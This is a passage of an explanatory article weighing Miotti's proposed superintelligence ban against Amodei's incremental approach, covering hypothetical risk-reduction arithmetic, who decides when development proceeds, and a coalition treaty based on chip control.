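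How much a delay helps depends on what people can learn during it. Suppose that superintelligence built today had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that every five years of safety research halved the risk. A two-year delay would reduce it to about 15 per cent, and a ten-year delay to 5 per cent. If the research made no progress, the risk would be 20 per cent after either delay. Miotti's claim that slowing down does nothing is therefore too strong unless safety research cannot make progress. But if the research progresses slowly, most of the risk would remain after the short delays that companies are likely to accept.

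The two camps also disagree about who should decide when to proceed. Under Amodei's first step, evaluators could observe and warn, but the company could continue unless it had agreed to obey them, and it would have a commercial reason to judge its own safeguards adequate. Under a prohibition, nobody could proceed until a legislature or a treaty body changed the rules, and officials who fear blame might keep the ban long after it stopped being useful. Competitors who agree to slow their products may also break competition law unless the government authorises the agreement.

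The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 would have created an international agency. He now rejects a global regulator and wants a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. The coalition would start with agreements between pairs of countries and rely on deterrence and the West's control of advanced chips. It would be easier to form than a worldwide organisation, but it needs the United States, whose president has refused to restrain AI. The West's leverage over China may also be weakening. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought China was still several years behind.
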